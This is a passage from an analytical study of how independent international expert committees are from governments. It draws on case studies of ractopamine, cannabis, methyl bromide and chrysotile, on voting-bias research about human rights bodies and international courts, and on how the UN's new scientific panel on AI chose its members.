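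The scientific advice came from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, which has no permanent members. According to FAO (2011), scientists respond to a public call, the two organizations keep lists of experts, and their staff choose members from the lists for each meeting. No government nomination is required. WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* forbid members to request or receive instructions from any government and require them to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Members get travel costs and a daily allowance but no fee. They may not vote on scientific questions, and any member who disagrees can have a separate opinion included in the report.

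These rules still leave governments some means of influence. WHO consults the national authorities before appointing anyone to the panels from which it draws committee members. Its Director-General may also alert a committee's chair to any opinion in a report that could harm a member state's interests, and the chair may then delete that opinion without telling the rest of the committee. A government with influence over the Director-General could use that power, though there is no sign that any did so in the ractopamine case.

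The committee's calculation (FAO 2010) began with a small human study in which 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no acute effect on the heart. The committee divided this by 50, using a factor of ten for differences between people and a factor of five for sensitive individuals and the small sample. The result, 1.34, became an acceptable daily intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms for a person weighing 60 kilograms. The committee then proposed limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. The estimated daily intake was about 50 micrograms for someone whose meat always contained the maximum, and 9 micrograms with median residues.

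China doubted these limits. Laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing fed the drug to pigs for thirty days and measured the residues in their organs. In the Wuhan study, the lungs held more than the liver or kidneys and still had detectable residues nine days after the drug was withdrawn. Chinese delegates told Codex that such organs were an important part of the diet in Asia, and in 2009 Codex asked the experts to review the data.

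Five members did so by electronic meeting, because FAO and WHO lacked the time and money for a regular one. They saw no reason to change the limits. According to a 2012 US paper from the American Institute in Taiwan, in effect the American embassy there, one qualification was that a separate limit for lung might be needed if people in China ate a lot of it.

The members' employers make the finding more convincing. Four of the five worked in Germany, France or Britain, which were all in the EU at the time, and one of them worked for France's food safety agency. The fifth was a consultant in the United States. If home governments had been steering the group, its finding should have leaned towards the EU's position, but it went against that position. However, none of the members worked in China. The experts were also still dependent on the manufacturer, though independent of governments, because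 most of the committee's evaluations rely on unpublished data that belong to companies.

The delegates argued about the limits for years. According to the official report on the 2011 session, reproduced in part by the University of Reading (2011), supporters said the experts had reviewed the limits three times and that further delay would undermine their work. Opponents said questions about lung tissue remained open. They also objected to drugs used only to promote growth, and wanted Codex to consider consumers' concerns. China's delegation pointed out that China and the EU together accounted for 70% of the world's pork production, and argued that a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility.

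Codex rules require every effort to reach consensus before a vote. In 2011 the delegates held a secret ballot on whether to vote on the limits, which then stayed at the last step before adoption. A year later, in Rome, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) reports that delegates voted 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to hold the vote, and 69 to 67 for the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* gives the same final count and also lists seven abstentions.

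The secret ballot weakens the claim that instructed delegates are accountable, because nobody outside a delegation could check how it had voted. Even its own ministry had to rely on the delegate's account.

The US report says that opposition rested mainly on non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns. That description is a little unfair to China, whose objection about lungs was scientific. According to the same report, work on a lung limit was still pending. The EU also had its own scientific advice. Its food safety authority, EFSA, had evaluated the committee's acceptable intake in 2009, and the EU cited that opinion when it said the drug's safety was still uncertain. The secretariat of the FAO/WHO committee replied that EFSA had reviewed the published assessment but not the raw data. The criticism is fair, but the EU's delegates were following one group of scientists against another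 rather than ignoring science.

Adoption of the standard did not open the European market. In October 2012 EU ministers confirmed the import ban, in conclusions that the pig industry site 3tres3 (2012) reprinted. A draft of those conclusions, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), had included further plans, such as strengthening the participation of EU experts in the FAO and WHO risk assessment bodies. More European scientists might well improve the committee's work, but the EU, having lost the vote, was also turning its attention to who sits on the committee.

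The draft also suggested dropping work on a standard early if consensus was clearly out of reach. The EU had already tried something similar in Rome. With others, it opposed sending zilpaterol, another veterinary drug, to the experts, on the grounds that it would block consensus on any limits and the assessment would waste money. FAO's legal counsel advised that drugs meeting the criteria had always gone on the list for assessment, and Codex added zilpaterol to the list. If the EU had succeeded, there would have been no finding, and nobody would have had to pressure the experts.

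### Cannabis

The Single Convention of 1961 sorts drugs into schedules, each with its own controls. Cannabis was in both Schedule I and Schedule IV, which is for Schedule I drugs that are particularly liable to abuse and ill effects and have little or no therapeutic use. According to FAAAT, a drug policy group, cannabis had been there since the treaty came into force in 1964, and WHO launched a scientific review in December 2016.

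WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence carried out the review. Its members, like those of WHO's other expert committees, may not take instructions from governments. The committee found that cannabis impairs movement and thinking, raises the risk of psychotic illness and can cause dependence. But it found that cannabis has medical uses, and it found no evidence that cannabis was as harmful as heroin or the other drugs in Schedule IV. It recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV and leaving it in Schedule I. It also recommended several changes for related substances.

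The decision was up to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 members are states, and required a simple majority. The results of 2 December 2020 come from the Commission's *Implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2020). Its *Commission on Narcotic Drugs decisions taken at its reconvened sixty-third session* (2021), which contains the final text of the decisions, gives the same vote counts. THC is the main psychoactive substance in cannabis.

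| WHO recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Move THC to Schedule I of the 1961 convention, beside cannabis | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Three further steps that depended on moving THC | – | – | – | No vote |
| Delete the separate entry for extracts and tinctures | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
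| Exempt cannabidiol preparations with at most 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
| Place certain medicines containing THC in the lighter Schedule III | – | – | – | Rejected by consensus |

The delegates therefore adopted one of the experts' eight recommendations, by a margin of two votes. The press mostly reported that one, which makes the committee look more influential than it was.

Only Australia, Ecuador and South Africa supported the WHO committee in all four roll calls, and twenty states opposed it in all four. The other thirty, including the United States and every EU member on the Commission, voted with the experts on some questions and not on others, or abstained. Canada, El Salvador, India, Mexico, the United States and Uruguay voted to take cannabis out of Schedule IV but against moving THC, while Afghanistan, Hungary and Peru did the reverse.

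The vote on cannabidiol was the most lopsided. WHO's representative said that cannabidiol is not psychoactive and has no potential for abuse, and that a medicine made from it treats severe childhood epilepsy. The United States and the EU had both approved that medicine, so they are unlikely to have thought the compound dangerous, yet the United States and all twelve EU members on the Commission voted against the exemption. WHO's representative had acknowledged that some states might find it difficult to measure THC to an accuracy of 0.15%, the most that the approved medicine contained. The proposed limit of 0.2% was slightly looser, but delegates may have doubted that their laboratories could apply even that. Delegates are better placed than pharmacologists to know what their customs laboratories can do, and a rule that those laboratories cannot apply is a bad rule even if its pharmacology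 is sound.

The recommendation on extracts and tinctures also concerned legal drafting more than medicine. The WHO committee thought the separate entry unnecessary because the treaty already controls these products as "preparations" of cannabis. A state could accept all the committee's medical findings and still prefer to keep the entry. The US delegation said in its explanation of vote, *CND* (2020), that the Commission had spent two years considering the recommendations' effects as well as the reasoning behind them.

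The change to Schedule IV took effect in April 2021. It withdrew an official judgment that cannabis has almost no medical value. Cannabis is still in Schedule I, so the change did not legalize it, and governments could keep their domestic bans.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, flour mills and stored food, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by the start of 2005, apart from limited exemptions, including one for uses that the parties agreed were critical. A government seeking this exemption submitted a request broken down by crop or use. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee evaluated the request, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel made a recommendation, and the parties decided, normally by consensus.

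Governments nominate people to the panel, but under terms of reference that the parties adopted in 1996, members serve in a personal capacity and accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. A code of conduct requires them to disclose business and financial interests related to their work.

A government could still argue with the experts openly. The U.S. government (2004) addressed its request for 2006 to two scientists, in Australia and Mexico, as well as to the protocol's secretariat. In an executive summary on its requests, the government wrote that it was "vitally important" for the technical committee to recognize that the criteria for methyl bromide differed from those for earlier exemptions. Alter expects states to treat a trustee this way, appealing to the mandate because they cannot give orders.

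The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* lists the amounts the parties first allowed each country for 2005. The American entries total 8,942 tonnes, just over half of it for tomatoes and strawberries. The list is detailed enough to include 907 kilograms, or one American ton, for smokehouse ham. The United States then requested a supplement of about 2% of its 1991 baseline. PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, gives a final total of 9,500 tonnes for the United States, out of 16,050 for all sixteen countries with exemptions.

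For 2006 the United States requested about 9,400 tonnes, or 37% of its baseline of roughly 25,500 tonnes. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2*, the parties approved a first list and said that states should try to allocate the panel's recommended quantities in line with it. They sent some American sectors back to the technical committee to reassess, and the U.S. government (2005) supplied more information about them in January. That July an extraordinary meeting approved further amounts, including 437 tonnes for American pepper fields, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005). PAN North America puts the American total for 2006 at 8,075 tonnes, about 85% of the request.

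It is hard to say how much the experts' judgment changed during this process. The second review gave the United States another chance to make its case, so the extra tonnage may reflect better evidence about peppers, American persistence, or both. But the parties consulted the experts again before allowing more, although they did not have to.

*Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide Uses Despite Ban* (2006), by the campaign group Beyond Pesticides, reports that the United States asked for 7,100 tons for 2008 and the parties granted 5,900, although the technical committee had recommended a larger cut. These seem to be American tons, which would make the figures about 6,400 and 5,350 tonnes. They need some caution, because the report dates the ban to 2006, while the American regulator, EPA (2005), gives the correct year.

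Even so, the American allowance fell by more than 40 percent between 2005 and 2008. Some of that decline would have happened anyway as farmers found substitutes. But each year the United States had to justify its request crop by crop to specialists who could recommend less, and it regularly got less than it asked for. The parties also made exaggerated requests easier to detect. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/9*, they told the panel to report every year how much each state had requested, how much the parties had agreed to, and how much the state had authorized or used.

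The methyl bromide experts also had a broader task than WHO's two committees, because the parties' criteria required them to consider whether substitutes were economically feasible as well as whether they worked. PAN North America says environmental groups had warned that this economic test would keep the chemical in use. The groups may have been right, but the test also meant that a government could not dismiss the experts' advice for ignoring farmers' costs.

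### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, accounts for nearly all the asbestos still in trade. When the parties to the Rotterdam Convention list a substance in Annex III, exporting countries have to share safety information, and importing countries can decide in advance whether to accept shipments. The convention does not ban chrysotile or any other chemical.

As on the Stockholm committee, governments designate the experts on the Rotterdam Convention's Chemical Review Committee. The Rotterdam committee considers whether the evidence from states that have banned or restricted a substance meets the convention's criteria. At its 21st meeting, it reviewed 35 notifications on 18 pesticides and rejected many of them, often because the country had not assessed the risk under its own conditions of use, according to IISD's *CRC-21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance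 Landscape*.

The committee recommended listing chrysotile. Listing requires consensus among the parties, and Insurance Journal (2011) reports that Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected at that year's conference. Australia, Chile and the EU were among those in favor. A few countries blocked the listing again at the eighth conference. In Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*, Arthur Frank of Drexel University called this "the tyranny of the minority".

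In 2023 Switzerland, Mali and Australia then led a proposal to change the procedure by adding a new annex. The proposal eventually had 14 co-sponsors. According to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*, the countries that had objected to listing chrysotile joined 15 others to defeat it. The campaign group also criticizes the United States, a non-party that spoke against the proposal as an observer and urged the parties to keep working by consensus. Even someone who wants chrysotile listed can share that concern, because a state that joined a treaty on the understanding that it could not be outvoted has reason to object when others want to change that.

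The most recent conference, the twelfth, met in Geneva in April and May 2025. The parties agreed to list the insecticide carbosulfan and certain formulations of another pesticide, fenthion. They could not agree on eight other recommendations, including those for chrysotile, mercury, the weedkiller paraquat and methyl bromide. A few countries that still use the pesticides among these in farming would not agree to list them. The chrysotile listing was still blocked fourteen years after the 2011 conference, with no sign that the experts had changed their minds.

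The Stockholm Convention's parties met in Geneva at the same time and achieved more. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that they listed two complex groups of industrial chemicals for elimination, with exemptions for specific uses. They also reopened an earlier listing to add an exemption for the aircraft industry, which many delegates said must not become a precedent. Governments designate the experts under both conventions, so the experts' status does not explain the difference. The Stockholm parties can offer exemptions to a reluctant state and, as a last resort, vote by a three-quarters majority. The Rotterdam parties cannot vote on listings, so a single government can block one.

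### Free findings and effective ones

An expert body can reach its finding without pressure from governments and still have no effect on the outcome. It can also be effective because it gave governments what they wanted. The four cases provide more evidence about effectiveness than about freedom from pressure.

Much depended on what would happen if the delegates failed to agree.

| Case | Rule for delegates | If they do not agree | What became of the experts' advice |
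|---|---|---|---|
| Ractopamine | Majority vote after efforts at consensus | No international limit | Adopted by two votes; EU ban continued |
| Cannabis | Simple majority | Old schedules remain | One recommendation of eight adopted |
| Methyl bromide | Consensus in practice | No exemption from the ban | Requests cut, in 2008 by less than advised |
| Chrysotile | Consensus | No listing | Blocked from 2011 to 2025 |

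The parties to the Montreal Protocol and the Rotterdam Convention both worked by consensus, which strengthened the experts' influence in the first case and weakened it in the second. American strawberry growers would have had no exemption without an agreement, so the United States had to persuade the other parties, and a favorable opinion from the technical committee was the best way to do it. The countries that opposed listing chrysotile needed no agreement to keep the existing position, so they didn't have to persuade anyone and could ignore the experts.

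Excluding abstentions, the ractopamine limits passed with 51% of the vote and the change to Schedule IV with 52%. Both would have failed under a two-thirds rule, but the experts' findings would have been the same. It would therefore be a mistake to judge a committee's independence by how often delegates adopt its advice.

It is harder to establish whether the findings were free of pressure. Each committee displeased some governments that had a strong interest in the result: the EU and China over ractopamine, 25 states over cannabis, the United States over methyl bromide and the objecting countries over asbestos. This is good evidence that those governments did not control the result, but weaker evidence about governments that liked it. The voting figures cannot show whether the United States, which was happy with the ractopamine finding, influenced the experts. The employers of the five reviewers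 in 2010 are better evidence on that point, but only for one review.

The chrysotile finding is limited evidence of the experts' independence, because a country that can block a listing at the conference gains little by pressuring them beforehand. The same is true of states that can file a difference at ICAO. The asbestos exporters may have left the committee alone because they could block the listing later. If the parties dropped the consensus requirement, the committee's recommendations would matter more, and governments might take more interest in whom they designate.

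States can also affect whether experts review a substance at all. Cannabis was in Schedule IV for more than fifty years before WHO launched its review, and the EU did not want experts to evaluate zilpaterol. Funding also affects this work. At the 2012 Codex session, the United States and the EU, which were on opposite sides over ractopamine, jointly asked for more funding for the expert committees. They also raised the possibility of funding from non-governmental sources, which would have to comply with FAO and WHO rules meant to protect the committees' independence.

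None of this proves that the experts were right when delegates disagreed with them, because the experts were usually answering a narrower question. The ractopamine committee asked whether residues at a certain level would harm people who ate the meat. It did not ask whether farmers should give healthy animals drugs to make them grow, an ethical and political question that delegates are entitled to consider. The experts also assumed that farmers would use the drug as recommended. Their secretariat told Codex that residues from misuse were outside the committee's mandate and that governments had to provide controls and surveillance. So a delegate from a country with few meat inspectors could accept every number in the committee's report and still have a good reason to vote against the limits.

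## What voting records show about national bias

Members' individual votes are better evidence of national influence than governments' reactions to a finding, because researchers can use the votes to check whether members favor their home state, its allies or its region. This requires a body that decides many similar cases and publishes who disagreed. Human rights committees and international courts fit that description better than most technical bodies do.

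### Telling bias from general leniency

The simplest method is to count how often members side with their own governments. *Voting Behaviour and National Bias in the European Court of Human Rights* (2004) examined how often judges on that court and on the International Court of Justice did so. A high count is weak evidence of bias by itself, because the government may have had the better case. Comparing a member's vote with those of colleagues on the same case helps to check this, since the colleagues saw the same evidence and had no tie to the state.

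Even this comparison can make general leniency look like favoritism. Suppose a committee member votes for her country's allies in 30% of the complaints against them, while her colleagues do so in 15% of the same cases. If she also votes for unrelated states 28% of the time, compared with 14% for her colleagues, she is more reluctant than they are to find that any state broke the rules. Her extra leniency towards allies is 15 percentage points minus 14, or one point.

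Legal tradition and profession cause similar problems. A former judge may defer to national courts more than a former campaigner would, and allied countries often have similar legal systems, so a member can seem loyal to an alliance when she is applying the law as she learned it. To separate the two, researchers need members who share a legal tradition but not an alliance, or the reverse. With enough votes, a logit regression can make many such comparisons at once. It estimates how each factor changes the odds of a vote for the state, which are the chance of a vote for it divided by the chance of a vote against. If a member has a 20% chance of voting for the state, her odds are one to four, and doubling them raises the chance to 33%, not 40%.

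### Votes on the Human Rights Committee

Members of the Human Rights Committee can publish separate opinions only when the Committee decides complaints from individuals. Vera Shikhelman, a legal scholar, coded these decisions by hand and has used the resulting data in three studies.

*Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee* (Shikhelman, 2016) found some geographical and political patterns in members' votes and less evidence of cultural ones. These patterns usually did not change the Committee's final decision. *Diversity and Decision-Making in International Judicial Institutions* (Shikhelman, 2017) examined members' region, gender, legal system and profession. The most significant pattern was that Western members favored states from their own region in immigration cases. On most issues, members' backgrounds had no significant influence.

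One of the earlier results was that members who came from government or diplomacy were less likely than others to vote for states, which is a reason to be cautious about judging independence by job title. Perhaps former officials are better at judging the excuses governments make. But the result concerns states in general, and an official could be hard on most governments and still protect one.

Shikhelman (2025), in *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds in the United Nations*, asked whether a right's status at home affects how a member votes on that right abroad. The theory that members act as agents of their states suggests, for instance, that a member from a country with a free press would promote free speech. Personal experience could have the same effect or the opposite one, since someone who has lived under censorship may care more about free speech. The working paper of the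 same title covers all 571 decisions on the merits from 1997 to 2013, in which 57 members cast 8,317 votes. About 16% of the votes cleared the state completely.

The table shows the results of the working paper's separate tests for each type of case. The multipliers are calculated from its regression coefficients. A multiplier above 1 means that members from states with a better record, or from the wealthy states of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), were more likely to vote for the accused state.

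| Type of case | Share of decisions | Votes in the test | Measure of the home state | Odds of voting for the accused state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political rights | 18.3% | 1,525 | Physical integrity, per point | × 0.92 |
| Freedom of assembly | 5.9% | 16 | Freedom of assembly, per point | × 1.7 |
| Freedom of speech | 12.6% | 1,046 | Freedom of speech, per point | × 1.2 |
| Freedom of religion | 17.1% | 1,419 | Freedom of religion, per point | × 1.2 |
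| Women's rights | 1.2% | 17 | Women's political rights, per point | × 6.5 |
| Due process | 62.0% | 5,157 | Judicial independence, per point | × 1.4 |
| Immigration and asylum | 9.3% | 774 | OECD membership | × 3.6 |

Only the last two results are statistically significant. The large figure for women's rights rests on 17 usable votes and means almost nothing. The due process result is also shaky, because it reverses when the model combines all the cases and disappears after controlling for how the majority voted. With seven tests, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold by luck is about 30%. The immigration result is stronger because it passed a 1% threshold in this test, and the interaction between OECD membership and immigration cases remained significant in every version of the combined model.

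The effect is smaller in practice than "3.6 times the odds" suggests, because members from both inside and outside the OECD usually voted with the majority. For an immigration complaint against a state that scores zero on the working paper's general human rights scale, the model estimates that if the majority found a violation, a member from outside the OECD had a 1.7% chance of voting for the state and a member from inside it had a 5.8% chance. If the majority cleared the state, the chances were 82% and 94%.

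However, controlling for the majority's vote can hide influence. OECD nationals made up almost half the Committee during the period, so a shared leaning could sometimes have produced the majority. In the combined model without this control, the odds are still about 2.2 times higher for OECD members in immigration cases and about 1.4 times higher in other cases.

The working paper describes a 2013 decision that illustrates the pattern. Canada had refused asylum to a Christian priest from Pakistan because its authorities did not believe his account. The majority of the Committee held that sending him back would violate his rights to life and not to be tortured. Seven members, six of them from OECD states, disagreed. They said he had not shown anything irregular or arbitrary in the Canadian procedure, so the Committee had no reason to overrule Canada.

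None of the seven was Canadian. Their position is legally respectable, since officials who interviewed the man were probably better placed to judge his honesty than a committee in Geneva. It also suited every wealthy country that receives asylum seekers. Shikhelman reads the immigration votes as a sign that members sometimes act as agents protecting their countries' interests, but according to the working paper, honest belief or a wish for reappointment could also explain them. Votes alone cannot separate these motives, though comparing members who sought another term with those who had decided to leave might help.

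Members from OECD states were also somewhat more likely to vote for states in general, which seems odd because those countries tend to have good human rights records. Members from states with high scores for physical integrity, which covers abuses such as torture and political killings, were less likely to vote for states. This counts against one suggested explanation for the OECD result, that people who have never experienced serious abuses sympathize less with victims. The general OECD result is also no longer statistically significant in the combined model after controlling for each member's identity. That is a severe test, because people rarely change nationality and the control therefore absorbs most of the difference between countries.

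### What a published vote leaves out

No member wrote a separate opinion in 65.5% of the 571 decisions, and five or more members did so in less than 4%. Some of this agreement may come from the procedure. A member serving as rapporteur prepares a draft with the UN secretariat before the full Committee discusses the case, and the others may hesitate to depart from it. The public does not learn the rapporteur's name. If a rapporteur wrote a lenient draft for a friendly state and everyone accepted it, the decision would appear unanimous and the bias would not show up in the data.

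The 571 decisions also exclude complaints that the Committee refused to hear. Spain appears in 29 decisions on the merits, but in 96 when rulings on admissibility are included. A member who wanted to protect Spain could have argued that a complaint was inadmissible, and the main dataset would not record that. The coding of votes is also crude, because a member who accepted one claim out of five counts as having voted against the state, just like one who accepted all five.

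The most serious gap in the voting evidence comes from recusal, which keeps members out of the cases where their own government has most reason to press them. Stricter recusal therefore leaves fewer votes that could reveal loyalty to the home state. Researchers have to look instead at votes involving allies or states in the same region or economic group, where pressure is weaker and votes are more likely to reflect shared opinions.

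### Milder reviews for friends of the United States

The UN treaty committees also review states' regular reports. Nobody publishes individual votes on these reviews, but researchers can compare the final texts. One study shows that allies of the United States tend to get more positive reviews from the Committee against Torture, according to *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, a blog post from the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus.

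The study covers reviews from 2002 to 2017. A computer program counted the points of praise and concern in each review, and the study compared the ratio of the two with how often the reviewed state voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. States that voted with it more often received more favorable reviews. Voting with Russia or China made no such difference. The proposed explanation is that the United States paid at least a quarter of the UN's annual budget and had shown that it would withhold funds over criticism of its friends.

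According to the model, a state that voted with the United States 81.5% of the time would receive about 35 fewer points of concern for each point of praise than one that did so 4% of the time. Because this gap is so wide, its direction is more trustworthy than its size. Some versions of the model also found that more oppressive states got more positive reviews. The Committee may be that unreliable, but the counting method is at least as likely to be at fault. One paragraph about systematic torture counts for less than six paragraphs about prison conditions, so a state with many minor failings can look worse than a state with one terrible failing.

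The study leaves out who sat on the Committee, so it tests whether the body as a whole favors a donor's friends, not whether members favor their home states. Its opening example also fits poorly with a claim about allies, because Ukraine received little criticism in 2014 while Japan, one of America's closest military allies, received a great deal. Japan did, however, vote against the United States more often than Ukraine did.

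*Contextualizing Donors’ Interests* (2021) complicates the explanation. It examined reviews under the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights and found that states with a trade agreement with the United States received more criticism. It argues that the committee responds to what the United States wants from its partners in the area under review. That could be right, since a country may want its trading partners to have strict labor standards. But once donor influence can explain both mild and harsh reviews, it is hard to say what evidence would count against that explanation. Alter made the same complaint about principal–agent theory.

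*Friendly advice* (2024) comes closest to testing the effect of members' own ties. It linked the Committee against Torture's criticism of states between 2001 and 2022 to its members' home countries. States that traded with those countries received more criticism, and the communications with them more often had features of what the article calls "socializing" rather than "disciplining" criticism. The amount of criticism therefore gives no sign that members favored their countries' trading partners, though trade is a loose measure of friendship.

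### Experts compared with governments as reviewers

Governments also review each other's human rights records directly. In the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, a state presents a report to the UN Human Rights Council and other governments respond to it. All 193 UN members took part in the first round. The reviewers speak for their states, so the procedure is a natural comparison for the expert committees.

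foraus summarizes the research on state-run human rights bodies as showing that governments often blame rivals and overlook abuses by allies. By contrast, people widely regard the independent experts as more accurate. This supports the expert form, but a reputation for accuracy is not the same as accuracy, and reviewers who are supposed to be neutral may get the benefit of the doubt.

Carraro (2017), in *The United Nations Treaty Bodies and Universal Periodic Review*, compared how politicized the treaty committees and the Universal Periodic Review seemed, and how this affected their credibility. Politicization had only negative consequences in the committees but also had some positive ones in the review, which Carraro had not expected. A plausible reason is that governments act openly as governments in the review, and their recommendations carry diplomatic weight, whereas experts who seem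 to act for a government lose their credibility as independent judges.

The evidence on state-run bodies is mixed. The study of the Committee against Torture contrasts its result with earlier work on the UN's former Commission on Human Rights, where states held the seats, which found that norms explained the Commission's criticism better than states' interests did. Together, the two projects show that a body's formal composition is a poor guide to what its reviews will look like. They do not show that delegates were fairer than experts, because they measured different things.

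### Judges in cases involving their own states

International judges provide a harder test of independence. They usually have salaries and long terms, and judging is their main job, so their home governments have less leverage over them than over unpaid committee members. They also sit in cases involving their own country, from which committee members withdraw. The International Court of Justice allows this, and a state in a dispute there may appoint an ad hoc judge for that case if it has no national on the bench.

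Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favor the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. They found weaker evidence that judges favor states with similar political systems, and weaker evidence still for shared language and religion. They found little or no evidence that regional or military alignments mattered. The Court had decided only dozens of cases since 1946, according to an earlier version of the paper, so fine distinctions between these factors call for caution.

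Ma and Guo's later study of the same court, *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favor their home or appointing states. It also found that judges favor states that share their majority language.

Some of this bias may come from selection rather than pressure, since a government can choose an ad hoc judge whose published views already support its argument. The votes of permanent judges are a better test of loyalty because those judges joined the Court before anyone knew which disputes would come up.

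*Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre 2025) found that judges divided along lines similar to those between their home states in the UN General Assembly, a less reassuring result about geopolitics than the 2005 study's. It used non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to estimate each judge's position on a scale that places judges who tended to vote together close to each other. The similarity to General Assembly divisions could arise even if governments never contacted the judges, because states and the lawyers they train may share the same views about colonial history or the use of force. The study had to leave out unanimous votes, which don't show who disagrees with whom, so it describes how the judges split but not how often.

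The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more favorable. Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, analyzed dissents and found no evidence that judges systematically followed cultural or geopolitical biases, but some evidence that insecure careers affected their impartiality. Judges from former socialist states were more likely than others to vote against their own governments, according to the research review in Shikhelman's working paper, and were also harder on other former socialist states. The working paper mentions a similar result from the International Criminal Court, where all the defendants were African and panels with more African judges were more likely to decide against them, though that study had very few cases.

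The European court's change to non-renewable terms in 2010 allows a more direct test of whether the prospect of reappointment affects judges. In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig compared judges' separate opinions before and after the change. Under the new terms, judges wrote more separate opinions, and more of these criticized the state that had appointed the judge, while fewer defended it. Judges were also more likely to treat violations as systemic problems and to advise their states on how to fix them.

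This is the best evidence in the group that tenure rules change behavior, because it compares the same institution under two rules. It also fits the prediction that members become more independent of their home governments once they no longer need them. Some doubt remains because governments may have nominated different kinds of people once they knew they could not replace them after a few years. Opinions are also voluntary, and a judge can criticize the home state in writing without changing the outcome of the case.

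Research on courts has produced differing findings. *US Influence In International Trade Courts*, a study of the WTO's Appellate Body, calls the existing evidence on impartiality mixed. The difference between The Hague and Strasbourg may be partly due to their caseloads. The court in The Hague mostly settles disputes between governments, while the court in Strasbourg mostly hears individuals' complaints against governments, so a vote for the home state means something different in each.

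### Applying the test to technical estimates

These results may not carry over to scientists and engineers. Measurements can rule out some answers to a technical question, whereas a treaty's words often allow several honest readings, so national preference should have less influence on a technical body. But a single technical judgment can be worth a great deal to one country, as on the continental shelf commission. The immigration votes suggest that background matters most where a group of states has a direct interest in the answer, and many technical questions involve such an interest.

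Technical bodies also provide fewer voting records to study, because some take no votes on scientific questions and others deliberate in private. Even when a committee publishes dissenting views, these may not reveal national bias, because a member who gets a number changed slightly during the discussion has no reason to dissent from the result.

Estimates have an advantage over legal opinions because events sometimes prove estimates wrong. If each member of a panel wrote down a number before the discussion, a researcher could later compare their errors. One expert who expects a substitute for a pesticide to arrive later than it does may just be pessimistic. If experts from countries that use the pesticide keep making that mistake and their colleagues do not, national bias becomes a much better explanation. For methyl bromide, the Montreal Protocol's yearly figures on use already provide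 the outcomes for this comparison, though not the individual estimates. The figures would need careful reading, because farmers cannot use more than the exemption allows.

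## Expert panels on AI that already exist

Several international panels already advise governments on AI. They are too new for anyone to check their members' estimates against later events, but their rules and early disputes are on record. Nationality may be a poorer guide to a member's interests on these panels than on older technical bodies, because an AI expert can depend more on a company than on a government.

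### How the UN chose its forty scientists

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest membership. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which provides for forty members who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They write one report a year assessing existing research on non-military AI, and can add shorter thematic briefs. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel could explain what a compute threshold would achieve but presumably could not recommend one.

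Candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could apply without a government's nomination. The Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended forty people, whom the Assembly appointed. The resolution required him to give "due consideration" to nominations from states. It allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and it excluded UN employees. The panel's *FAQ* reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. Recent elections to the Human Rights Committee had at most two candidates per seat.

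An open call weakens the home government's control over selection, but it also gives most of the choice to one office. Governments had disagreed about this when they negotiated the resolution. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. When the Assembly appointed the members, the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, repeated that selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit.

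The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote on its members, held on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative cited sovereignty and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Her reported objection was to the panel itself, not to any of its members.

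Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia, citing his links with Russian institutions and saying that he managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists him as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission and managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a narrower job than running the bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other thirty-nine experts.

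States have more power over the panel as a whole than over any one member. At a review planned for 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The members should still have more than a year to serve at that point. Alter calls this kind of decision recontracting, and no government can do it alone.

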